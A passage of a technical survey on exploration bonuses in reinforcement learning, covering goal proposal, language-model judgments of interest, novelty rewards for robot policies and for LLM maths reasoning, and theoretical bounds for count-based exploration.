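In the corridor, a designer could list the ten positions, the key and the 50 display numbers, which makes 61 candidates for 1,000 states. With five displays, there would be 261 candidates for 6.25 billion states, because each extra display adds 50 candidates but multiplies the number of states by 50.

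The agent then discards a candidate if any of these holds:

- The agent has never observed it.
- The agent's value estimates suggest that it can't be reached.
- An agent trying to reach it would do so about as often as an agent trying to avoid it.

The last test removes the display numbers and leaves the positions and the key. The agent samples from the remaining goals in proportion to

u(g) = R(g) + 1/√N(g)

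where N(g) is the number of times it has achieved goal g and R(g) is the average reward it received when it did. Before the first reward, R is zero for every goal, so the agent is counting visits in a space that the designer and the pruning have already narrowed.

Once the agent succeeds at two goals more than 60% of the time, it can combine them. For example, "at position 10" and "holds the key" together describe a state one action away from opening the door.

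Bagaria and Schaul tested this on MiniHack, a set of puzzles based on the dungeon game NetHack, using words from the game's messages as candidate goals. The agent had to push boulders into a river to make a bridge, and it outperformed the same learning algorithm without proto-goals in every version of the task. The word "water" was a useful but ambiguous goal, because it appeared both when a boulder went into the river and when the player fell in. The combination "boulder and water" was more specific.

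In a level of the puzzle game Baba Is You, the method beat Agent57, a strong agent with its own novelty bonus. Agent57 made no progress in 200 million frames, but it could solve the level given up to a billion, and it didn't need anyone to design a list of candidates. Bagaria and Schaul also report that without pruning, impossible combinations took over the method's list because they always looked novel.

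In a taxi task, the controllability test always discarded the passenger's destination as a goal, although the destination affects the reward. This did no harm because the policy still received the destination as input.

A successor handles goals written in ordinary language. MAGELLAN, from Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, uses a language model to predict the agent's chance of success at each goal. It favours goals for which this prediction has changed most:

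progress(g) = |C(g) now − C(g) earlier|

where C(g) is the predicted chance. A goal whose chance has risen from 20% to 50% scores 0.3, while goals at which the agent always succeeds or always fails score zero. In a text-based environment, this was the only method that mastered every goal without experts grouping the goals in advance. Gaven and colleagues had to let the language model adapt, because keeping it fixed gave poor results.

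An agent that has never achieved a goal shows no progress on it. MAGELLAN can select such a goal by generalising from similar goals or by choosing at random, which it still does 20% of the time at the end of training.

### Asking a model what looks interesting

Language models can also compare states directly. *Motif* (2023) built a reward from a model's preferences between NetHack messages. Llama 2 ranked a message about a staircase above "It's solid stone", since stairs can lead to progress. The quality of the reward depends on the model's knowledge of the task. FLAN-T5, for example, described NetHack as a first-person shooter. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) used a model to pick promising states to return to.

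The designer often supplies part of the judgment. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), the designers prompt a language model to judge whether a NetHack message is helpful, and give killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs as example goals.

SENSEI, which Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, introduced, works from images. It shows GPT-4 pairs of images from an earlier round of exploration and asks which is more interesting. A smaller network learns these preferences and gives each new image a score. The agent's reward combines this score with the disagreement among several models about what will happen next:

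reward = α · interest + β · disagreement

In one MiniHack task, α is 1 and β is 0.1 in most states. In the most interesting tenth of states, α drops to 0.3 and β rises to 1. The agent therefore heads for something interesting, such as a key, and then tries actions whose outcomes it can't yet predict.

Both terms are necessary. In a task that required fetching a key and opening a chest, an agent rewarded only for interest often brought the key to the chest and then stayed near it, because it earned a reward at every step there, while opening the chest ended the attempt. Interest doesn't fade with experience, so it doesn't measure novelty by itself. An agent rewarded for both interest and disagreement solved the task more often than one rewarded only for disagreement, although neither received the task's reward.

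Sancaktar and colleagues also took steps to make GPT-4's judgments more reliable. GPT-4 sometimes mistook entrance staircases for exits, so they replaced the staircases with floor tiles. For a simulated robot desk, they first selected contrasting pairs with a hand-written rule that used the simulator's data. They then compared GPT-4's answers from two camera angles and kept the 69.7% of pairs on which the answers matched. A version in which GPT-4 wrote its own description of the desk worked about as well as one with a human description, so the prompt mattered less there.

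### Venture and the novelty of a task

A robot policy that starts from a pretrained model already has general features. In a vision-language-action model, for example, one part interprets camera images and a written instruction, and another, the action head, generates the movements. Designers usually make such a policy explore by adding random noise to its actions, which rarely produces a long new sequence.

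Yardımcı (2026), in *Venture*, added a novelty reward to one of these policies, GR00T N1.7. The method applies random network distillation to the output of the vision-language part, together with the robot's joint positions and other state readings. It standardises the prediction error e with a running mean m and standard deviation σ:

z = (e − m)/σ, and r′ = r + β · max(z, 0)

The constant β makes the average novelty reward over an attempt equal to a tenth of the reward for success. Because z compares each state with recent ones, the novelty reward doesn't disappear when everything has become more familiar. Its scale depends on the starting values of the running mean and variance. In a replay of stored attempts, the novelty reward settled at 0.08 to 0.09 times the reward for success, but with poor starting values it averaged 2.3 to 2.9 times the reward for success.

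Before training, Yardımcı tested whether the signal could recognise unfamiliar tasks. The policy had already been fine-tuned on ten tasks, and it failed all ten attempts at 65 of 90 others. A novelty predictor learned from attempts at tasks the policy could solve. The test measured how often an attempt at an unsolved task scored higher for novelty than a new attempt at a solved one, where chance is 0.5. In the results below, the solved and unsolved tasks both come from the pool of 90, so the predictor couldn't succeed merely by recognising which collection a task came from.

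| Policy | Where the predictor reads | Probability of ranking the unsolved task higher |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | Vision-language output | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Action head's input | 0.44 to 0.46 |
| π0.5 | Vision-language output | 0.95 to 0.97 |

The difference may arise because the action head's input describes a nearly finished movement, and a robot may reach and grasp in much the same way whether or not it knows the task. The choice of layer also matters in language models. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) found that several intermediate layers gave a cleaner novelty signal than the last layer alone.

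### What one training run can show

Yardımcı then trained two copies of GR00T N1.7 on the 90 tasks, one with the novelty reward and one with action noise alone. He left out the ten tasks from the original fine-tuning to test whether the policy would forget them. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts at those ten tasks.

| Successes | With novelty reward | Noise alone |
|---|---|---|
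| The 65 tasks that started at zero, during training | 3 of 1,156 | 5 of 1,106 |
| The ten original tasks, after training | 75 of 100 | 66 of 100 |

The novelty reward produced no gain on the unsolved tasks. The small difference in favour of noise could easily be due to chance, since two equally good runs with eight successes between them would split them at least this unevenly about 70% of the time. Both averages are below 1%, which rules out a large improvement in this run. However, each policy attempted each of these tasks only about 17 or 18 times, so a slower benefit could easily have been missed.

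On the original tasks, the policy trained with the novelty reward did better, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Yardımcı ran the starting policy three times on the same object placements, and it solved 74, 75 and 67 attempts. Those runs differed by almost as much as the two trained policies did.

In a larger test early in training, with 300 attempts per policy, the starting policy solved 231, the policy trained with the novelty reward solved 215, and the policy trained with noise alone solved 199. The drop from 231 to 199 is too large to be chance (p = 0.0005), so the policy trained with noise alone had got worse. But this doesn't establish that training with noise alone generally causes more forgetting, because there was only one training run per condition.

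Each run has a random seed, which determines, for example, the noise in the robot's actions. An early lucky success can change what the policy learns afterwards. Testing the two finished policies more times measures their performance more precisely, but it doesn't show how different the policies would have been with other seeds.

Suppose repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 8 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 8√2, or about 11 points, so a gap of 9 could easily be due to chance. With three seeds per condition, as Yardımcı plans, the standard deviation of the difference between means falls to 6.5, and only gaps of about 13 points or more would be clearly larger than chance variation.

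A single run in which the policy learned many of the 65 tasks would have been good evidence that the method can work, but this run's failure to do so doesn't show that it never works. A comparison cited by Yardımcı provides some further evidence against a simple novelty bonus. On another set of simulated robot tasks, a novelty bonus had a success rate of 55.5%, compared with 58.4% for action noise. On the hard tasks, the rates were 10.5% and 13.3%.

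### Recognising a task and solving it

A predictor could score perfectly on Yardımcı's ranking test and still not guide the robot toward its goal. The vision-language output depends on the scene and the instruction, and both may be unfamiliar from the first image. Suppose the robot has to open a drawer, and z is 2 in every state of this task and 0 in every state of familiar tasks. The ranking is always right, but the robot earns the same reward for waving its arm as for pulling the handle.

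To guide exploration, the novelty signal has to distinguish states within the task, but that may not be enough, because knocking over a cup can be as novel as gripping its handle. Knowing the goal isn't enough either. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration with Foundation Models* that vision-language models could infer a game's objective from its images but consistently failed at precise control.

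Yardımcı's planned experiments would help locate the problem. If the robot reaches more novel states but still doesn't solve more tasks, the proposed remedy is to reward learning progress, measured by how fast the prediction error falls. If the states it reaches don't become more novel, the reward was too weak and β has to rise.

### When a task turns on a small physical detail

Features based on descriptions tend to leave out small physical differences that can decide whether a task succeeds, because they seldom matter in conversation. A plug that is two millimetres short of its socket looks almost the same as one that is fully in, and many people would describe both in the same words, but only the second makes the lamp work. IVE's scene graphs use relations such as "stacked on" and "near", so they can record that a lid is on a jar but not whether it is screwed tight. For the puck-striking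 robot in *Poke and Strike*, the decisive property was friction, which a single image may not reveal.

*Reward-Zero* (2026) uses CLIP's image-text features to score how close a robot is to completing a described task. In a test of whether the score rises from one stage to the next, its accuracy was 72%. The score is useful as a rough guide, but an agent relying on it could easily miss a step that changes little in the image.

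The camera's position also matters. Sancaktar and colleagues moved the camera at their robot desk so the arm would hide fewer objects, but this made the lights that respond to the buttons harder to see.

More detailed descriptions would capture more of these differences but would also bring back nuisance variation. If a caption included every number on the corridor's display, the agent would again treat each number as novel. Tam and colleagues note that the right level of detail depends on the task, since using a tool requires information about objects that navigation doesn't.

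Designers can add measurements that images lack, as Venture does with the robot's state, or let the features change during training. *What You Think is What You See* (2026), for instance, keeps training a vision-language agent's visual encoder as the agent explores, and rewards the agent for errors in its predictions. A small bonus for differences that the features ignore, as in staged exploration, would still let the agent discover that the last two millimetres matter.

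## What counts as new when a language model is graded on its answer?

When a language model learns to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning, a program often checks only its final answer, so the designer knows from the start which feature determines the reward. The wording of a solution can vary endlessly without changing the grade. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) uses this fact to build an exploration bonus that counts answers and ignores the text leading up to them.

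### How training on answers reduces variety

In this kind of training, the policy is the language model, the state is the question plus the text written so far, and an action adds the next token, which is a word or part of one. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at each question and gives each one an advantage:

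A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the attempts in the group are all wrong or all right, every advantage is zero.

Nothing in this reward favours variety. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the problem indifference to diversity, since a model that always solves a question the same way gets as much reward as one that can solve it in five ways. The harm shows up in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a model solves each of two questions 5% of the time, and training raises this to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

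*Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) measured this effect on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.8% | 78.7% |
| 32 | 82.0% | 84.6% |
| 64 | 87.7% | 86.8% |
| 128 | 91.4% | 88.4% |

Song and colleagues found that the loss begins during training, on the training questions. They compared all the attempts a model made while learning with the same number of attempts by the untrained model. The learning model solved questions faster at first but ended up solving fewer. It also gave fewer distinct answers to the questions it had not yet solved. This is surprising, because an unsolved question has only zero advantages and so provides no signal for changing the model's answers. They attribute this to the model using one network for all the questions, so that when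 training concentrates its answers to solved questions on a single answer, its answers to the others also become less varied.

### Counting answers

A visit count over whole solutions would be useless, because a model hardly ever writes the same long solution twice. Answers are much easier to count. Even with many attempts, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same. The bonus for giving answer a to question x is

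b(x, a) = min(1, 1/√N(x, a))

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. Song and colleagues multiplied the bonus by 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the model, and added it to the advantage. They applied it only to the reasoning and not to the tokens of the answer itself, so that the model couldn't collect bonuses by attaching odd answers to the same reasoning.

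The experiments used two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, and two training sets, an easy one of 7,500 questions and a medium one of 3,840, with three random seeds for each combination. The bonus consistently helped the models solve more training questions, especially in the medium set. On new competition problems, however, it clearly helped only Llama trained on the easy set.

### Paying for answers already known to be wrong

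Song and colleagues raise an objection to their own bonus. The 1/√N rule comes from estimating an average from noisy rewards, but this grader always gives the same answer the same grade, so one try is enough to show that an answer is wrong. Yet over 100 visits to a wrong answer, the bonuses add up to 18.6, 17.6 of it after the first visit. If each question were a separate learning problem, the model should never return to an answer already graded wrong.

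They reply that the questions aren't separate, because what the model learns on one changes its answers to others. A bonus for rare answers can therefore speed up training by keeping the model trying alternatives. But they suspect that returning to wrong answers too often hurts the model on new questions.

They therefore subtracted a constant b₀ from the bonus. With b₀ = 0.5, which they used only for the medium set, an answer receives a positive bonus on its first three visits, nothing on the fourth and a negative amount after that, reaching −0.4 on the hundredth. For the easy set they used b₀ = 1. Since the original bonus never exceeds 1, this version only penalises familiar answers and never rewards new ones.

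Correct answers also become familiar. If every attempt in a group is right, the advantages are all zero, so only the penalty would remain, and it would push the model away from the correct answer. Song and colleagues switch off the bonus for such groups.

Subtracting a constant has zero expected effect on the model's update, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Any improvement over the plain count must come from how updates behave in finite batches or from switching the bonus off for all-correct groups, and the comparison changes both at once.

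### Penalising repeats within a batch

A count over the whole of training doesn't require variety at any one time. A model could earn a large bonus by giving the same rare answer in all eight of its attempts, which would do nothing for pass@8. Song and colleagues' other method looks only at the current batch of n attempts:

b = −(number of other attempts with the same answer) / n

If three of eight attempts give the same answer, each of them loses 2/8, or 0.25. This method has the opposite weakness, since a model could give the same eight distinct wrong answers in every round without being penalized. The penalty still increased variety on unsolved questions, where models gave 5.4 distinct answers per eight attempts with it, 4.9 with the count minus a constant, and 4.8 with neither.

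The table shows pass@1 and pass@32 on the test problems at the end of training, in percent.

| Model and training set | No bonus | Count | Count minus a constant | Penalty on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, easy | 21.5 / 39.5 | 23.3 / 42.5 | 22.8 / 41.7 | 23.8 / 42.6 |
| Llama, medium | 19.6 / 36.2 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 22.7 / 41.0 |
| Qwen, easy | 38.1 / 59.3 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 38.2 / 61.0 |
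| Qwen, medium | 39.9 / 58.0 | 39.2 / 58.0 | 41.9 / 58.9 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

In all four cases, the count minus a constant improved pass@1 and the penalty gave the best pass@32. Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between seeds. Without a bonus, the standard deviation of pass@1 across seeds was 1.0 to 1.8 points.

The models also tended to peak before the end of training. At its best point, training without a bonus reached a pass@32 of 46.5, 47.4, 63.4 and 62.7 in the four cases, higher than any method's final score. When we compare best points, the count minus a constant still gains 1.0 to 2.5 points in pass@1, but its effect on pass@32 ranges from −2.6 to +1.5. Much of its final advantage in pass@32 therefore comes from slowing a decline that a designer could also avoid by stopping training early.

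### When a small set of answers helps

Song and colleagues also studied a simplified problem in which K possible lines of reasoning lead to only m answers. They proved that a small m doesn't help by itself. If trying one line of reasoning reveals nothing about where the others lead, the learner may have to try a number of them proportional to K before it finds the best answer.

Suppose instead that after seeing a wrong answer, the learner can rule out a fraction ρ of the other lines of reasoning that lead to it. If a share p of all lines lead to the best answer, the expected number of tries before finding one is at most

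(1 − ρ(1 − p)) / p

With p = 1/1,000, this is 1,000 tries when ρ is zero and about 101 when ρ is 0.9. The benefit of counting answers therefore depends on how well the model generalises between different routes to the same answer, which is hard to know in advance for a real language model.

### Counting states within the reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, measure novelty in the reasoning instead of the answer. Their method, MERCI, uses a second copy of the language model to turn each partial solution into a list of numbers. A small network then estimates a pseudo-count from these numbers with Lobel and colleagues' coin-tossing method, using 20 coins. For a solution of l tokens, the bonus is

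B = √( (1/l) · Σᵢ 1/Nᵢ )

where Nᵢ is the pseudo-count at token i. The square root comes after the sum because variances add up along a solution, but standard deviations don't. If each of 100 steps contributes a variance of 1, the total uncertainty is √100 = 10, whereas adding the standard deviations would give 100. MERCI then compares bonuses within a group, ignores those below average, and caps the rest so that a novel wrong answer keeps a negative advantage.

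The pseudo-counts marked Python code and specialised terms as novel, as well as new lines of reasoning. The model couldn't run code in the maths tasks, so the designers added a rule excluding code from the bonus. They also kept only the highest-scoring tokens, and only where several occurred in a row. As with earlier novelty measures, someone had to decide by hand what counted as nuisance variation.

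On six maths benchmarks, MERCI raised the average pass@k of a GRPO-trained model from 65.8% to 67.4%, with k between 8 and 256 depending on the benchmark. The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, a school competition, where pass@256 rose from 50% to 60%, which is three more of the 30 questions. Pass@k fell slightly on three of the benchmarks.

MERCI restored only some of the variety lost under GRPO, as a test on writing database queries shows. On queries for databases unlike those in training, Llama solved 94.6% of tasks within 16 attempts before training, 82.9% after GRPO and 85.6% after GRPO with MERCI. The bonus reversed less than a quarter of the drop in tasks solved, although it also raised single-attempt accuracy from 74.7% to 78.0%.

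### Comparing hidden states

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepExp, which compares whole solutions using the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. RepExp averages the last layer's hidden states over each solution to get a vector, then computes the bonus with E3B's formula, summing over the current group of attempts instead of earlier states. If m attempts have identical vectors and the rest point in unrelated directions, each of the m earns about 1/m. Because the sum restarts with every batch, RepExp, like Song and colleagues' penalty on repeats, rewards variety within a group rather than novelty over the whole of training.

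On the 2024 AIME, a Qwen model trained with RepExp needed 80 attempts to match the GRPO version's result with 256. Across three benchmarks, RepExp matched or exceeded the untrained model's pass@k at large k, with slightly lower pass@k at small k.

Tuyls and colleagues also used the bonus without any training, to choose which of many finished solutions to check first. For strong models, this usually found a correct solution in fewer checks than random selection, but for the weakest it did no better or did worse. The bonus also didn't help when the solutions were sampled very randomly, probably because incoherent text looks novel without being right.

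### Comparing what each answer would teach

Two solutions can differ in meaning and still change the model in much the same way. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, therefore define novelty by the direction in which a solution would update the model. In the model's last layer, each possible token k has a vector vₖ. Their method, G2RL, describes a solution by

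Φ = average over its tokens of (v of the chosen token − Σₖ pₖvₖ)

where pₖ is the probability the model gave to token k. A token the model was certain to choose adds nothing, because there is nothing to learn from it. The novelty of solution i is then

νᵢ = √(1 − Σⱼ wⱼSᵢⱼ²)

Here Sᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors Φ of solutions i and j, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. A correct solution gets 7.4 times the weight of a wrong one. If a solution has a cosine of 0.6 with every other solution in its group, its novelty is 0.8. Because the cosine is squared, a solution that would push the model in exactly the opposite direction counts as familiar.

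G2RL multiplies a reward of +1 or −1 by a factor that grows with novelty, so new correct solutions get a larger reward and new wrong ones a larger penalty. Liang and colleagues reason that a wrong solution close to the correct ones is probably a near miss, while one far from them is more likely to be nonsense. G2RL comes closer than the other measures to treating relevance as what the agent could still learn, and the correct solutions in the group help define that relevance.

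The table shows results in percent for Qwen3-4B. The entropy bonus rewards randomness in token choice, and EVOL-RL uses a separate model to measure similarity of meaning.

| Method | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10.0 | 32.5 | 76.9 | 90.8 |
| Entropy bonus | 16.1 | 41.5 | 79.0 | 93.2 |
| EVOL-RL | 17.5 | 39.8 | 80.0 | 93.5 |
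| G2RL | 20.1 | 45.0 | 80.8 | 93.6 |

In every column, G2RL did best, but the entropy bonus, which doesn't account for meaning or learning, improved on GRPO by more than half as much as G2RL did.

### Comparisons from 2026

These scores come from different models and training runs, so they can't be used to rank the novelty measures. In their June 2026 survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues note that nobody had yet compared such bonuses on a shared benchmark. Even the simplest baseline gives inconsistent results. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), an entropy bonus made almost no difference to a Qwen3-8B model, and a method that rewards differences in meaning only slightly outperformed GRPO.

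*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* offers a more controlled comparison, though it doesn't include answer counts. It tests three measures of novelty in hidden states and two ways of using the result as a bonus. The first adds the bonus directly to the reward of the model being trained. The second trains a separate explorer model with the bonus, then has a student model learn from the explorer's shortest correct solutions before training on correctness alone. Both methods use the same total number of reinforcement learning updates. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B.

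| Novelty measure | How it is used | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.6% |
| Random network distillation | Added to the reward | 45.1% |
| Random network distillation | Separate explorer | 48.9% |
| Bonus adapted from RepExp | Separate explorer | 48.1% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | Separate explorer | 47.4% |

All three measures worked with a separate explorer, and how the bonus was used mattered more than the choice of measure. Adding the bonus directly also lowered scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests below those of the untrained model. A reward for correct maths answers doesn't measure this damage, so it can't repair it.

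More variety in the explorer's answers wasn't always better. With a bonus four times the usual size, the explorer gave 23.6 distinct answers per problem on the 2024 AIME, but its student gave only 7.9, fewer than the 8.5 from a model trained without a bonus.

A bonus may also add little when a model's attempts already vary a lot. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a question-answering agent a bonus for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The range of questions the agent could solve grew more when it was rewarded only for correct answers. The untrained agent already used 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem. However, a hardware conflict stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of its 1,000 steps, so this result is weak evidence against the bonus.

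### Different routes to the same answer

Suppose a model proves the same theorem once by induction and once by contradiction. Both proofs end in the same statement, so the second is a repeat if only distinct answers count as new. This corresponds to the narrowest sense of relevance, in which a difference matters only if it changes the immediate reward. But a method that doesn't improve the grade on this question may be the only one that works on a later question.

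Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, use the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 as an example. Two solutions that apply the quadratic formula with different intermediate steps follow the same strategy, whereas factoring into (x − 2)(x − 3) is a different one. Their method asks a larger language model to group the attempts at a question by strategy, and then divides each advantage by a power of the group's size f:

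new advantage = A / f^α, with α between 0 and 1

Suppose seven of eight attempts use the formula, one of them with an arithmetic slip, and the eighth factors correctly. The correct attempts start with an advantage of 0.38. With α = 1, the factoring attempt stays at 0.38, while each correct use of the formula drops to 0.05. The penalty for the slip also shrinks, from 2.65 to 0.38, so the model gets less correction for mistakes in its most common strategy. If all eight attempts were correct, every advantage would be zero, so factoring would gain nothing.

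Hu and colleagues average pass@k over all k up to a limit. For Qwen2.5-7B with up to 64 attempts, this average on AIME problems was 0.131 before training, 0.116 after ordinary training and 0.160 with their method. Gains over ordinary training were much smaller in physics and medicine, at 0.008 and 0.004. The results also depend on how the judge distinguishes strategies, just as results in robotics depend on the features taken from pretrained models.

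Other tasks have no short answer to count. Song and colleagues restrict their method to questions whose answers can be checked and are limited to a manageable number, which excludes essays and most work done by software agents. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adapts RepExp to open-ended tasks, where a model grades each response against a list of criteria. RepExp computes its bonus from hidden states, which exist for any text, so it needs no final answer, but the bonus can also reward differences that the criteria don't cover.

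*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that varies an agent's plans instead of rewarding novelty. The agent writes a short strategy before each action. The method samples the strategy with more randomness than the action, because random actions on a phone screen often just tap different points on the same button. During training, the agent also sees some of its earlier strategies and has to propose different ones. On a set of programming problems, the untrained model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. After training with this method, it solved 73% on a single attempt, compared with 64% for the best alternative.

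## When is plain counting the better choice?

Plain visit counting comes with a mathematical guarantee that most weighted alternatives lack. Strehl and Littman proved that an agent with a bonus of β/√N will, with high probability, act almost as well as possible on all but a limited number of steps. Suppose there are S states and A actions, and we accept a loss in value of up to ε. As Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018) explain in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, the number of worse steps then grows no faster than

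S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

apart from logarithmic factors. The proof doesn't assume anything about where the rewards are or which features predict them. It only requires the agent to tell the states apart.

If the agent ignores the display in the corridor instead of counting every state, S² falls from 1,000,000 to 400 and the bound shrinks 2,500-fold. When the reward is known, algorithms with tighter guarantees need experience proportional to S instead of S², so the reduction for them is 50-fold.

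These formulas describe the worst case, so they are more useful for comparisons than for predictions. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound for the 20 combinations of position and key is about a trillion steps, but an agent acting at random opens the door after 285 on average. The β in the proof is also a worst-case value. If we allow a 10% chance of failure and assume the proof requires 1,000 visits to each state-action pair, β is about 26, whereas the reward for opening the door is 1. The experiments by Strehl and Littman and by Bellemare and colleagues used values between 0.01 and 0.05.

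With five displays, S² is about 4 × 10¹⁹. Martin and colleagues point out that the bound gives no guarantee about a trained agent when most states go unvisited. The bound is therefore a reason to prefer plain counting only where the agent can visit nearly every state.

Merged states can have a guarantee too. In the 2018 analysis, the agent counts, learns and acts on groups of similar states, and g is the most that merging can change the value of a state, either under the best policy or under any policy that treats each group as one state. The agent's loss has three parts:

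- Planning with merged states misjudges the best achievable value by up to g.
- Learning in the merged task leaves a loss of up to ε, which the analysis sets equal to g.
- The learned policy's value in the real task can differ from its value in the merged task by up to g.

The total loss is at most 3g, and the bound on the number of steps now depends on the number of groups. Merging states that differ only in the display gives g = 0, so the agent loses nothing. But at the door, the optimal value is 1 with the key and 0.14 without it. If those two states are merged, any single value for both is off by at least 0.43 for one of them. That makes g at least 0.43, so the guarantee allows a loss of 1.3, which is more than the whole reward.

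### The cost of leaving out the key

Suppose a designer leaves the key out of the features, and the agent visits each position 100 times without the key. The bonus at every position is then β/10. When the agent picks up the key and walks to the door, it receives β/10 at each of the nine positions on the way, or 0.9β in total. A count that included the key would give β at each position, or 9β in total.

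If only the bonus omits the key, the agent may still reach the door by chance and learn from the reward. If the policy omits it too, no fixed rule can solve the task, because the agent must step left at position 5 before it has the key and right afterwards.

Counting an irrelevant feature costs extra visits, while leaving out a relevant one can make the agent fail altogether. Ali Taïga and colleagues made this asymmetry precise. If the bonus is √p times as large as the proof requires, with p above 1, the agent needs p times as much experience. If p is below 1, the bound on the probability of failure rises from δ to

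δ/2 + K·(δ/2K)ᵖ

where K is the number of groups times the number of actions times the required visits to each. With the assumptions used above for β, K is 60,000 and δ is 0.1. A bonus that is 10% too large then costs 21% more experience. One that is 10% too small raises the permitted failure rate from 10% to 76%, and at 20% too small the formula exceeds 100%. Real agents often succeed with bonuses hundreds of times smaller than the proof requires, so these percentages don't predict how often an agent will fail. They show that the proof tolerates an excess much better than a shortfall.

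Even a correct merge can produce a bonus that is too small if the count comes from a density model. Suppose a model of the corridor gives all 50 display numbers the same probability, and the agent has spent 90 of its 100 steps at one position without the key, so the group's true count is 90. The pseudo-count formula applies when one more sighting raises the count of a single state. Here it raises the counts of all 50, so the formula gives about 893, and the bonus is β/30 instead of β/9.5. The error is small while the agent spreads its visits evenly, and it grows as one group takes up more of its experience.

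Ali Taïga and colleagues also tested a mismatch between the bonus and the policy. Their agent had to cross a grid of nine rooms to reach a reward in the far corner. One version counted how often the agent had taken each action in each square. The other used a density model that treated all squares in a room alike, although the agent's policy could tell them apart. The room-level bonus rewarded changing rooms but didn't help the agent find its way across a room, so the agent failed completely when it took too few random actions. With enough random actions, it collected more reward in the first 10,000 steps than the agent using exact counts, and it worked over a wider range of β.

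Merging states is therefore safest when they have similar rewards and lead to similar groups of states, and when the policy doesn't need to tell them apart. If a designer can't check these conditions, keeping too many states separate is less risky than merging too many, provided the agent has time for the extra visits.

### What ignoring the reward costs

Plain counting ignores the reward, so an agent using it may visit states that couldn't matter. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies the extreme case, in which the agent explores without seeing any reward. The agent is then given a reward function and has to produce a nearly optimal policy for it without collecting more data.

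One method first learns a policy for reaching each state at each time step, then collects data by choosing among these policies at random. It collects little data on states that no policy can reach with a reasonable probability, but this does little harm because those states contribute almost nothing to any policy's value.

If each attempt lasts H steps, any method that prepares for every possible reward needs a number of attempts that grows at least as fast as S²AH²/ε². Learning with a known reward takes about SAH²/ε² attempts. Preparing for every reward therefore needs more attempts by a factor of S, which is 20 in the corridor without the display and 1,000 with it.

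The extra factor arises because an agent preparing for any reward has more to estimate. An agent that knows the reward mainly needs to estimate the average value of the next state for each action. This is a single number per action, with an error of about 1/√n after n samples. An agent preparing for any reward has to estimate the probability of every possible next state, because a later reward could make any of them valuable. The combined error in S probabilities can be about √(S/n), so the same accuracy takes S times as many samples.

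If the agent has to prepare for only N possible rewards, it needs N averages to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one is badly wrong is at most N times the chance for a single average. Since the chance for a single average falls exponentially with the number of samples, that number has to grow only with the logarithm of N.

*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) proves a bound of this kind for a plain count bonus. Its agent, UCBZero, sets every reward to zero and plans only to collect bonuses proportional to 1/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of times it has taken action a in state s. Rewards for each task are attached to the recorded steps afterwards. In the bound, the number of attempts is proportional to log N + ι, where N is now the number of tasks and ι is a logarithm that depends on the size of the problem. For the corridor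 without its display, with attempts of 15 steps, a million attempts and a 10% chance of failure, ι is about 23. Preparing for 1,000 tasks instead of one raises log N + ι from about 23 to 30, so the number of attempts grows by about 30%, whereas learning the tasks separately would take 1,000 times as much experience as learning one.

For a single task, UCBZero has the same bound as the version of its algorithm that receives the reward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that collecting reward during learning may not speed it up. These are worst-case bounds, so an agent that receives the reward could still finish much sooner in an easier task.

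In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) settled how the amount of exploration needed depends on H when the transition probabilities can change from step to step. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| What the agent knows while exploring | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| The reward | SAH³/ε² |
| A moderately long list of possible rewards | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε |
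| Nothing about the reward | S²AH³/ε² |

A list therefore removes the extra factor of S only when ε is very small. The second term in the middle row is SHε times the first. In the corridor with 20 states, H = 15 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 30 times the first, so at that accuracy the formula gives no saving over knowing nothing about the reward.

### Why good features can matter more than a known reward

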